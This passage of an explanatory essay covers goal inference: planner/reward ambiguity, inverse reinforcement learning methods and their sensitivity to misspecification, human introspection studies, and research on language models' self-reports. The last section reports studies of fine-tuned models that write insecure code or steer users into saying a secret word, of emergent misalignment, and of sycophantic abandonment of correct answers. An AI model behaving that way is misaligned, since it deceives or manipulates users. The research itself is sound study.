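The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture, is that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. For people, they take a true pair to be one that agrees with human judgments about when people are being irrational. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include this bias, its exact size, and an explanation of why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also judge the same behaviour differently, and a single person may change her mind about whether a choice was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information that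 the policy alone does not.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because showing that the true pair is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than the policy. If the robot really does misjudge tall boxes and then look up scores, the shortest program for its behaviour might do the same. The true pair would then be about as short as a pair can be, and the planner that ignores rewards would be slightly longer, because it would consist of the true pair and a wrapper. This is quite likely for a machine that engineers built from separate parts, but less likely for people, whose brains may not divide into a planner and a reward function. If they don't, the simplest program for a person's behaviour need not contain a recognisable pair.

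Even if simplicity can't choose between planners and rewards, it need not fail in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could similarly make the laws empty and put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions. But physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and see whether the same laws still hold, whereas nobody can install a new reward function in a person and see what her planner does with it.

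Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite pair, (−p, −R), is still a candidate. The program for (p, R) may be a few bits shorter than the program for (−p, −R), but this depends on the programming language. In a language where "pick the lowest" is a basic instruction and "pick the highest" takes two, (−p, −R) has the shorter program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the choice of language matters throughout, since in a specially designed language the true pair could have the shortest program. But designing such a language would require already knowing the true pair.

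An engineer might object that (−p, −R) is only another notation for the same robot. Some engineers write goals as costs to be minimised, and a robot that picks the lowest cost from −R is the same machine as one that picks the highest reward from R. This reply works for a robot that always chooses one way. It in effect adopts the rule that a goal is something an agent tends to bring about, which hardly anyone would reject. But the rule doesn't settle whether the robot is making a mistake when it sends tall vases right. The robot tends to do this, so the rule, strictly applied, makes it part of the goal and leaves the robot with no mistakes. If the rule allows for mistakes, it has to specify which actions count as mistakes.

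Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. We could count a program's running time as well as its length, but a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the simplest unhelpful pairs but allows mixtures, such as an agent that ignores rewards in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants to do whatever it does.

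The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner or the reward function that she can't get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree, which they take to show that people share such assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that even when people state which outcomes they prefer, inferring their reward function requires a model of how they form preferences, and a poor model may lead to a poor estimate. Even if the robot could talk and called the tall vases a mistake, the observer would still need an assumption, because the remark would be one more piece of behaviour and she would have to decide whether to believe it.

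Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's principle that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly right. It is a question of fact whether the robot's program contains a table that gives it a point for sending vases left, unlike the question of whether it *should* send them left. The observer can't answer the factual question because she sees only the robot's behaviour.

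### Looking inside

An agent that can read its own program has more evidence about its goal than its behaviour alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

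Alice's program could show which explanation is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the number labelled as her chance of winning in the first version is really her chance of losing, the same code belongs to an Alice who calls when she expects to lose.

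The parcel robot can do better than read labels. It can give its choice routine a different score table and observe what the routine chooses, a test nobody can run on a person. If the new table gives a point for putting fragile parcels on the right and the routine then chooses the right-hand belt, the routine is responding to the table. This counts against the explanation that the planner ignores rewards. One could save that explanation by treating the table as part of the fixed routine, but then "planner" would no longer mean the part that turns a reward function into behaviour. The robot can also trace how its software processes a tall vase. If the camera software classifies the vase as sturdy before the routine uses the table, and the table contains nothing about height, then sending the vase to the right is a mistake and not part of the goal.

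So the robot with the table largely escapes the ambiguity, but it still assumes that the table lists things to bring about, not things to avoid, and that the camera software's output stands for "sturdy". If the output stood for "belongs on the right", the robot would have classified the tall vase correctly. The second assumption is reasonable because the output matches sturdiness for nearly all other parcels, but anyone who judges the match this way has already counted the tall boxes as errors. The engineer's notes might settle what she meant the output to stand for.

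The trained network has a harder task. It could call its two output numbers, one for each belt, its reward, in which case its actions would always maximise that reward, as in the second row of the table. It could also call the whole network a fixed routine and its reward zero, as in the last row. Both descriptions accurately describe the weights, but the network would learn nothing from either that it couldn't have learned by watching its own arm.

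To find anything more interesting, the network has to decide what kind of part would count as a goal. It could look for a small group of weights which, when changed, makes it send fragile parcels to the right without making it worse at recognising them. Such a group would be a good candidate, because the goal of the robot with the table can also be changed without affecting its skill. The network could also require a goal to change more slowly than beliefs do, so a part that changes with every camera image is probably not the goal. These criteria are sensible, but they come from how people use the word "goal", not from the weights. The search may also fail. If every change that redirects the parcels also damages the network's ability to recognise them, its goal and its skill may not be separate parts.

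### Underdetermination and incompleteness

When several explanations fit all the available data, philosophers say the data *underdetermine* the explanation. This resembles incompleteness. If a formal system F proves neither a sentence G nor its negation, then some mathematical structures satisfy all of F's axioms and make G true, and others satisfy them all and make G false. Similarly, one reward function that fits the robot's behaviour may favour the shelf over the door, while another favours the door.

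But Gödel's theorems apply only to systems with enough arithmetic, and behaviour can fail to determine the rewards even without it. In the depot with two places, the observer learns that r₁ ≥ r₀. This inequality can be stated in the theory of real numbers with addition and order but no multiplication. That theory is complete, and a program can decide every statement in it. The rewards are still not unique, because many pairs of values satisfy the inequality, just as many pairs satisfy x + y = 10.

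Underdetermination also does not depend on self-reference. Unlike the higher-ranked machines in Alexander's families, an outside observer who sees only what the parcel robot does has no advantage over it. She must choose among the same possible planners and rewards as the robot does when it watches itself.

The remedies differ as well. Adding an axiom to a system of arithmetic leaves a new Gödel sentence, as long as the system stays consistent, but telling the observer how the robot's planner works and that the rewards are 0 and 1 settles the question about r₀ and r₁. If she instead assumes something false about the planner, she may never find out, because a planner and reward that together fit the robot's whole policy will fit everything it ever does.

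A limit of the kind Turing found does apply to the argument about simplicity, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. No program can return the length of the shortest program for every object, so an agent has no general method for ranking all planners and rewards by this measure. Even if an agent could compute every such length, simplicity would still not settle the choice between R and −R, because the two pairs differ by only a few bits and the choice of programming language determines which is shorter.

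## What makes goal inference work in practice

Engineers rarely need to prove which reward function an agent has. Suppose the depot manager plans to close the belt next week and wants to know where the robot will go instead. He needs an estimate of its goal that predicts this well, and some idea of how much harm a wrong prediction would do. An observer can often get such an estimate, but only watching the robot at its usual work may not be enough.

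### Changing the environment

The robot's behaviour in the previous section showed that it liked the belt at least as much as the loading door and the storage shelf, but not how the door and the shelf compared. The manager can find out by closing the belt for an afternoon. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turned this idea into a general method. An experimenter can set any transition probabilities between a fixed set of places, and in each resulting environment she sees the whole policy of an agent that acts optimally. The agent's reward depends only on which place it is in.

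She first looks for the best place. She puts the places in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other place. Its choice shows which of the two is at least as rewarding. One experiment can test every pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst place the same way.

She then offers the agent a gamble at each remaining place. It can stay there forever, or it can take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst place with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Suppose the belt is the best place, with a score of 1, and the door is the worst, with a score of 0. If the robot leaves the shelf for the gamble when α is 0.25 but stays when α is 0.5, the shelf's score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further experiment halves this range, and one experiment can again test every place. For a depot with 1,000 places, about thirty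 experiments are enough to find every score to within a thousandth: ten to find the best place, ten to find the worst and ten to score the rest.

The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the agent does in any environment, so Amin and Singh count such reward functions as the same. No series of experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so their method has to find the right answer only when the agent isn't indifferent.

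Few experimenters can rearrange a depot so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add and remove walls in a maze. If an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, nobody can tell whether it also values a square y on the way. But suppose that in another maze, where x is 11 steps away and y is 4, the agent goes to y and stays there. If its discount factor is 0.8 and no other square has any reward, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x.

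They tested this with a simulated agent on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They scored each estimate by its largest error on any square. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many combinations of mazes and settings. Their method instead repeatedly picks the new maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

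A robot that can run a copy of its own software in a simulated depot could do these experiments on itself, with any transition probabilities. But the experiments work only if the agent notices each change and makes a new plan. The trained sorting network doesn't plan, because it only turns a camera image into a choice of belt. If someone closed the left belt, the network might keep pushing vases against the gate. An observer who assumed it had replanned would conclude that it wanted vases at the gate.

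### A model of the agent's mistakes

Real agents also make mistakes, and an observer can allow for these with a rule that specifies how likely each mistake is. The most common rule is *Boltzmann choice*, in which the probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b)).

Q(a) is the expected value of taking action a now and continuing from there. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

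Suppose β is 2 and the robot gets one point more for putting a certain parcel on the left belt than on the right. It then chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Suppose an observer knows that one belt is a point better but not which, and sees the robot choose left eight times and right twice. Each choice of left multiplies the odds that the left belt is better by e², and each choice of right divides them by e², so the odds end up at e¹² to 1, or about 160,000 to 1. An observer who assumed perfect choices would have to conclude that the robot was indifferent, since it used both belts.

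Mistakes can also show how strongly an agent prefers something. With β = 2, the robot chooses left 88% of the time if left is better by one point, 98% if it is better by two and 99.8% if it is better by three. A perfect robot would choose left every time in all three cases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some environments Boltzmann choice reveals the reward function completely, while perfect choice reveals nothing about it.

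They found that other departures from rationality can help if the observer models them correctly. In one simulation, a driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver liked speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same with all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if he liked speed enough, and otherwise merged into the lane. This gave the observer 0.70 units.

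The observer usually has to guess β. If she takes it to be 1 when it is really 2, she will conclude that the left belt is two points better instead of one. Every difference she infers doubles, but the ranking stays the same. A negative β would reverse the ranking, as with the anti-rational planner in the previous section, so the observer has to assume that β is positive.

### Using two discount factors

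Even with exact choice probabilities, an observer can't tell how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues measure this ambiguity for an agent that gets a small bonus for keeping its choices random, which leads to Boltzmann choice. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the agent's behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that the n numbers left undetermined correspond to the values of the n states. For any values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function explains the behaviour.

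Behaviour under a second discount factor can supply the missing numbers. Suppose the engineer runs the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 and then with 0.5. Let D be how much more valuable it is to be at the belt than at the door in the first case, and D′ the same difference in the second. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, so they cancel when the observer compares the two sets of choice probabilities. This leaves two equations,

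0.9D − 0.5D′ = A and D − D′ = B,

where she can calculate A and B from the probabilities. So D = (A − 0.5B)/0.4, and once she knows D, she knows the reward function up to a constant.

The divisor, 0.4, is the difference between the two discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, she would have divided by 0.01, which would have multiplied any error in measuring A by 100. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that the result is stable only if the equations are not too close to redundant.

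Two sufficiently different environments can replace the two discount factors, but only because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends on just the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the state a move leads to, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains no matter how the engineer rebuilds the depot, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Using two settings also lets the observer test her assumptions. With one discount factor and one environment, any Boltzmann-like behaviour is consistent with some reward function. But if no reward function explains the behaviour in both settings, the agent doesn't follow the assumed rule with a single reward function.

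The method becomes less reliable if nobody knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried every pair of discount factors between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, on the behaviour of two agents in a small test environment. Each pair led to a reward function that explained the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these functions did badly on new tasks. With more agents, only the true discount factors produced a reward function that fit the behaviour.

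### When the model of the agent is wrong

Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model of people's mistakes affects goal inference. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the inference. The simulated people had biases such as planning only a few steps ahead, overestimating the chance of good outcomes or exaggerating their control over events. An observer watched them act in 20 small random environments and assigned probabilities to 64 possible reward functions. The observer's score was the probability it gave to the true one.

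When the observer assumed Boltzmann choice but the person had a different bias, she could do worse than if she had ignored the behaviour and treated all the reward functions as equally likely. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because he doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will conclude that the larger reward can't be worth much more to him. But an observer who knew the type of bias and was wrong only about its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

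Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between an inferred reward function and the true one by comparing how the two rank all policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that even the smallest error in the observer's assumed discount factor can lead her to infer a reward function that is practically unrelated to the true one.

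Suppose the robot can carry a parcel from the door straight to the van, or take it to the scales first. The robot gets 1 point for going straight to the van and nothing for the detour. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer believes it is 0.89. The table shows a reward function she might infer.

| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to van | 1 | 1 |
| Door to scales | 0 | −890 |
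| Scales to van | 0 | 1,000 |
| Value of the detour with discount factor 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the detour with discount factor 0.9 | 0 | 10 |

The inferred function explains the robot's behaviour perfectly in the observer's calculation, because the direct route is better by exactly 1 point under both functions. She could not detect her mistake even from the exact probabilities of Boltzmann choice. But if she gives the inferred function to a second robot with a discount factor of 0.9, that robot will take every parcel to the scales.

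An observer's wrong belief about the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a robot heading right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. If the robot loses 1 point for moving straight right and earns 2 for each diagonal move, heading right earns it 1 point on average. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will conclude that the robot likes moving straight right, even though that move loses it a point.

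Small errors in measuring behaviour can also matter, because an agent that very slightly prefers left behaves almost exactly like one that very slightly prefers right. With β = 2 and a difference of 0.001 points, the two choose left 50.05% and 49.95% of the time, and an observer would need about a million placements to tell them apart. By contrast, Skalse and Abate confirm that a wrong positive value of β doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

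These are worst-case results, and they allow reward functions as strange as the one in the table. Suppose the observer knows how strongly the robot prefers the direct route, and that no single move gains or loses more than 10 points. Her mistake about the discount factor can then change the comparison between the routes by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, so the second robot would choose the wrong route only if the two were almost equally good. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in this way, but point out that the true one must still be among them.

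This also helps explain why Chan and colleagues got more encouraging results when their observer assumed the wrong strength of bias. Their observer had only 64 reward functions to choose from, all with small numbers, and they averaged her score over many cases. They also compared her with an observer who assumed the wrong type of bias, who is easy to outperform.

### An agent that is still learning

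All these methods assume that the agent follows a fixed rule, but an agent that is still learning makes different mistakes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service customer who tries several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers. In the paper's model, a *learner* chooses actions and receives a reward after each one. A *predictor* sees the actions but not the rewards, and has to estimate the reward function at every step.

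One result concerns a *no-regret* learner. Its regret is how much less it has earned in total than if it had chosen the best action every time, and the average regret per step must shrink towards zero. Nothing else is known about how it learns. The predictor can simply assume that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. If all rewards are between 0 and 1, someone who acts on these predictions loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner does. For example, if a robot's regret over 10,000 placements is at most 100 points, someone acting on the predictions loses at most 101, or about 0.01 points per placement. If there are several states, the predictor uses the last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most 1 point per state.

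This rule finds the learner's favourite action but doesn't show how the other actions compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no predictor can guarantee more. Suppose a learner puts every parcel on the left belt from the start. It has no regret if left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, or if the two are worth the same. It behaves identically in both cases, so the predictor's estimate must be far off in at least one of them, however much data it has.

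They get a better result for a learner that follows Boltzmann choice using its current estimates of the rewards, if these estimates approach the true values quickly enough. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the reward function that would produce those frequencies. Suppose β is 2 and the left belt is one point better, but the robot starts out rating both equally and chooses at random for its first 100 placements. It then learns the true values and chooses left 88% of the time. After 1,000 placements, the predictor will estimate the difference at about 0.84 points, and after 10,000 at about 0.98. The first 100 placements still count, but they make up a shrinking share of the total.

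The guarantee is weaker if the learner hardly ever takes some actions, because the predictor then has little data about them. A very reliable robot, which almost never chooses the worse belt, is therefore hard to learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because a person would have to know the exact value of every option to follow Boltzmann choice perfectly.

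A learner could use the same methods on a record of its own actions, and it would have two advantages over the predictor. It knows what reward it received after each action, and it can try an action to see what reward it brings. The robot that puts every parcel on the left could settle the predictor's question by putting one on the right and checking the reward.

### Asking for comparisons

An observer who only watches has to wait for informative situations to come up, but one who can also ask questions doesn't have to wait. Amin and Singh mention earlier methods in which a program asks what the agent would do in a given state, or whether a particular reward is at least some number b. Ten reliable answers to the second kind of question can narrow a reward to about a thousandth of its original range. Most people couldn't say whether an unbroken vase is worth at least 0.6 to them, but they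 could probably say which of two shifts went better.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) studies such comparisons for goals with several parts. It assumes that a person gives each part a weight and compares the weighted totals, making mistakes that follow the same formula as Boltzmann choice. Suppose the manager cares about speed and breakages. He prefers one shift to another 73% of the time if it handled one more parcel an hour with the same number of breakages, and 70% of the time if it handled three more parcels an hour but had one more breakage. With β = 1, the 73% means that one more parcel an hour is worth about 1 point. The 70% means that three more parcels an hour and one more breakage are together worth about 0.85 points. A breakage therefore lowers a shift's total by about 2.15 points.

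The robot would need many answers to measure these percentages. According to Cherukuri and Lala, the number of comparisons needed is at most proportional to

d log(1/δ) / ε²,

where d is the number of parts, ε is the acceptable error in the weights and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The compared shifts also have to differ in enough ways. If they all used the same amount of electricity, the robot could not learn from the manager's answers how much he cares about electricity. The robot also needs measurements of everything that matters to him. If he dislikes noise and faster shifts are noisier, a robot without noise measurements will underestimate how much he cares about speed.

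### A person who knows that the machine is learning

In an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is trying to learn her goal and can act to help it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with proposing this approach in 2016 as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the manager wants all fragile parcels on the left or only those from a certain glassworks, and thinks the two are equally likely. The manager can sort one parcel himself while the robot watches. A vase from the glassworks is next to him. A vase from another maker is on the far side of the depot, and fetching it would take 2 points' worth of his time. If he only wanted to get his work done, he would sort the nearer vase, but that vase goes on the left under either rule, so the robot would learn nothing. Suppose also that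 ten vases from other makers will arrive later, and the robot loses 1 point for each one it puts on the wrong belt. If it has to guess the rule, it will lose 5 points on average, so the manager should fetch the distant vase and sort it to show the robot the rule.

Chan and colleagues note that the behaviour that earns the most reward does not always reveal the most about what is being rewarded. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but add that this would need testing with real people.

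The robot also has to realise that the manager is teaching. If it thinks he is just doing his job, it will look for a reward that makes the walk across the depot worthwhile, and it may conclude that he likes carrying parcels from the far side. Assistance games therefore still depend on a correct model of the person. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that the original game takes place in a single environment, which leaves some ambiguity about the reward function, and suggests combining the approach with several different tasks.

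### How accurate the estimate has to be

An estimate of a goal is good enough if its remaining errors wouldn't lead to a seriously bad decision. If an inferred reward function is close to the true one, as measured by the distance that Skalse and Abate use, choosing policies by the inferred function can lose only a small part of the difference between the best and worst possible scores. The observer can't measure this distance directly, because she doesn't know the true function, but she can check what would happen under every function she hasn't ruled out.

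Suppose Amin and Singh's method has shown that the shelf's score is between 0.60 and 0.70 and the packing table's is between 0.20 and 0.30. If the belt closes, the shelf is better for the robot whatever the exact scores are, so the manager needs no more experiments. If the table's score is instead between 0.55 and 0.65, sending the robot to the shelf could be a mistake, but the robot would lose at most 0.05 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to at most 0.5 points over the robot's whole future. The manager can then decide whether another experiment is worth running.

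This limit on the cost holds only if the observer's model of the robot is right. She can test the model by predicting with it what the robot will do in a new situation, such as when the belt closes, and then checking. A wrong prediction would show that something in the model is wrong, but the model could still be wrong even if the prediction is correct.

For example, the manager can't tell by watching the robot whether it sends tall vases right by mistake or because its goal is to put them there. The difference doesn't matter if he only wants a second robot that sorts the same way. But if he plans to install a better camera, he needs to know, because the robot would then start sending tall vases left only if it had been making a mistake. To find out, he would need someone to inspect the camera software.

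## What people and language models can report about their own goals

If the robot could tell the depot manager whether it meant to send tall vases right, he would not need anyone to inspect the camera software. People learn most of what they know about one another's goals by asking. But an answer is evidence about a goal only if a different goal would have led to a different answer. Psychologists have tested whether people's answers meet this condition, and computer scientists have more recently run similar tests on language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text.

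### How people come to know what they want

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in his self-perception theory that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behavior. A woman who notices that she has walked to work every day this month, although the bus is free, may conclude that she likes walking. On Bem's theory, the weaker or vaguer her feelings are, the more she relies on the same evidence as an outside observer. That evidence is ambiguous, as it is in inverse reinforcement learning, because she might walk because she likes exercise or because she dislikes buses.

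In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about the reasons for their choices. The classic evidence concerns groups. If most shoppers pick whichever item is on the right, and none of them mentions position, some must be wrong about why they chose, but an experimenter can't tell which ones. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but add that no experimental programme had continued its work. They propose to do so with their own experiments on *choice blindness*.

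In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) showed each of 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

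There were 354 swaps, excluding those shown to two people who saw how the trick worked. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13%. Interviews afterwards raised the total to at most 26%. People noticed more swaps when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

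Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he had liked the dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice. One participant, looking at a photograph of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the face because it was smiling. So some people could still report something about their original choice while looking at the wrong face.

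The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, but not that they had no reason for the choice they did make. A participant may have had a clear preference when she pointed but not remembered the face well enough to notice a different one two seconds later. She also had no reason to suspect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. A choice between two strangers' faces also tells us little about anyone's terminal goals.

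These results are compatible with the view that people have real but fallible access to their own desires. A thirsty person doesn't have to watch herself reach for a glass to find out that she wants water. Nisbett and Wilson mainly studied people's explanations for their choices, and someone can know that she wants to leave a party while being wrong about why.

There is also direct evidence that people can be accurate. Researchers can estimate from someone's choices how heavily she weighs each feature of an option, then ask her for the weights and compare the two. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest correlation found between people's reported and estimated weights is about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The paper adds that other studies found people less accurate.

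### Learning one's tastes by trying things

Sometimes a person can't report a preference for something because she has never tried it. The economist Charles Plott suggested that people discover their preferences through experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested this idea in an online experiment with made-up goods. The experimenters decided how much each good was worth to a participant, so they knew her true preferences, while she began with only guesses. The published version, *Preference discovery* (2025), reports that participants eventually learned most but not all of their preferences. They tried fewer new goods over time and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds.

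Leaving a preference undiscovered can be reasonable. Suppose a diner will eat at a restaurant twenty more times, and her usual dish is worth 6 to her. She thinks an untried dish has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10 to her and is otherwise worth 0. Its expected value is 1, so she loses 5 on average at the meal where she tries it. If she loves it, she gains 4 at every later meal, which averages 0.4 per meal given the one-in-ten chance. With nineteen later meals, the trial is worth 7.6 − 5 = 2.6, so she should order the dish. If she has only ten meals left, nine would follow the trial, making it worth 3.6 − 5 = −1.4. She should then keep to her usual dish, even though she may never learn that she would have preferred the other one.

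Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, conclude that people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would truly prefer. People are less likely to learn their true preferences if they are impatient, poor or averse to risk, or if the goods are rare or expensive. A person can therefore choose consistently for years and still be wrong about what she would like best, and an observer who infers her tastes from those choices will make the same mistake.

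However, tastes need not be terminal goals. If the diner's terminal goal is to enjoy her meals, she knew that goal before she ordered, and trying dishes teaches her which ones serve it.

### What language models report about trained tendencies

Like the trained sorting network, a language model has no line in its program that specifies a goal. But researchers can give it a new tendency by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. They then already know the right answer when they ask the model about that tendency.

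Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with openly available models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). The fine-tuning taught the models a behaviour but did not train them to describe it. The percentages in the table cover several questions about each behaviour.

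| What the model learned to do | One of the questions | Answers that showed self-awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a gamble to a smaller, certain reward | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write computer code with security flaws | Does it write secure or insecure code? | 82% |
| Get a user to say a secret word without saying it first | Which of ten listed words does it want the user to say? | 72% for "ring", 68% for "spring" |

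The models couldn't have copied these answers from descriptions in the fine-tuning examples, but they didn't necessarily examine themselves to produce them. Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a single *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. Trained only to reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour, the vector led to self-aware answers about as often as fine-tuning did (61% to 100% of the time). So whatever makes the model choose gambles may also make it answer "risk" when a question offers that word. Plunkett and colleagues likewise note that training a model to seek risk may also train it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

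Getting the user to say the secret word comes closest to a goal, because the model has to work towards it over a whole conversation. But the training doesn't show that the model wants this for its own sake, since it may have learned only how to play this game.

Plunkett and colleagues designed a test that is harder for a model to pass just by favouring a particular word. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth choosing an apartment. Each character weighed five features of the options, such as ceiling height, using weights the researchers picked at random between −100 and 100. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights the models were using from new choices the models made, and separately asked the models to report those weights.

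The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the fine-tuning, the same models gave reports that were almost unrelated to the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about apartments doesn't explain the correlation. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, because the researchers asked each question in a new conversation.

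When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people. Correlations also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained to have. The models' earlier reports were evidently worse partly because the models had no practice.

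Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect or whether learning the weights also gave them a tendency to report those weights. The weights also belonged to Macbeth and other characters the models were imitating. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe how it makes a certain kind of decision, but not that it can identify its own goals.

*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own hypothetical behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reporting some property of that answer. This would let it predict what it was going to do without knowing why.

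Language models' descriptions of themselves can also change when training makes them more harmful. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back when further training made them safer. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those fine-tuned on code.

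### Whether the report is about the model itself

A model can describe itself correctly just by describing what most models do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using twelve models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, with a separate rate for each of many school and university subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates and compared these predictions with several alternatives.

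| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

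Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. When models described themselves without seeing the test questions, they estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general.

A lack of differences between models doesn't fully explain the poor predictions. The share of measurable variation specific to one model was only about 4% in some tests, but as high as 97% in others. The largest and most recent models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, although the results can't rule out a small improvement. The models seemed able to describe models in general fairly well, but had nothing to add about themselves in particular.

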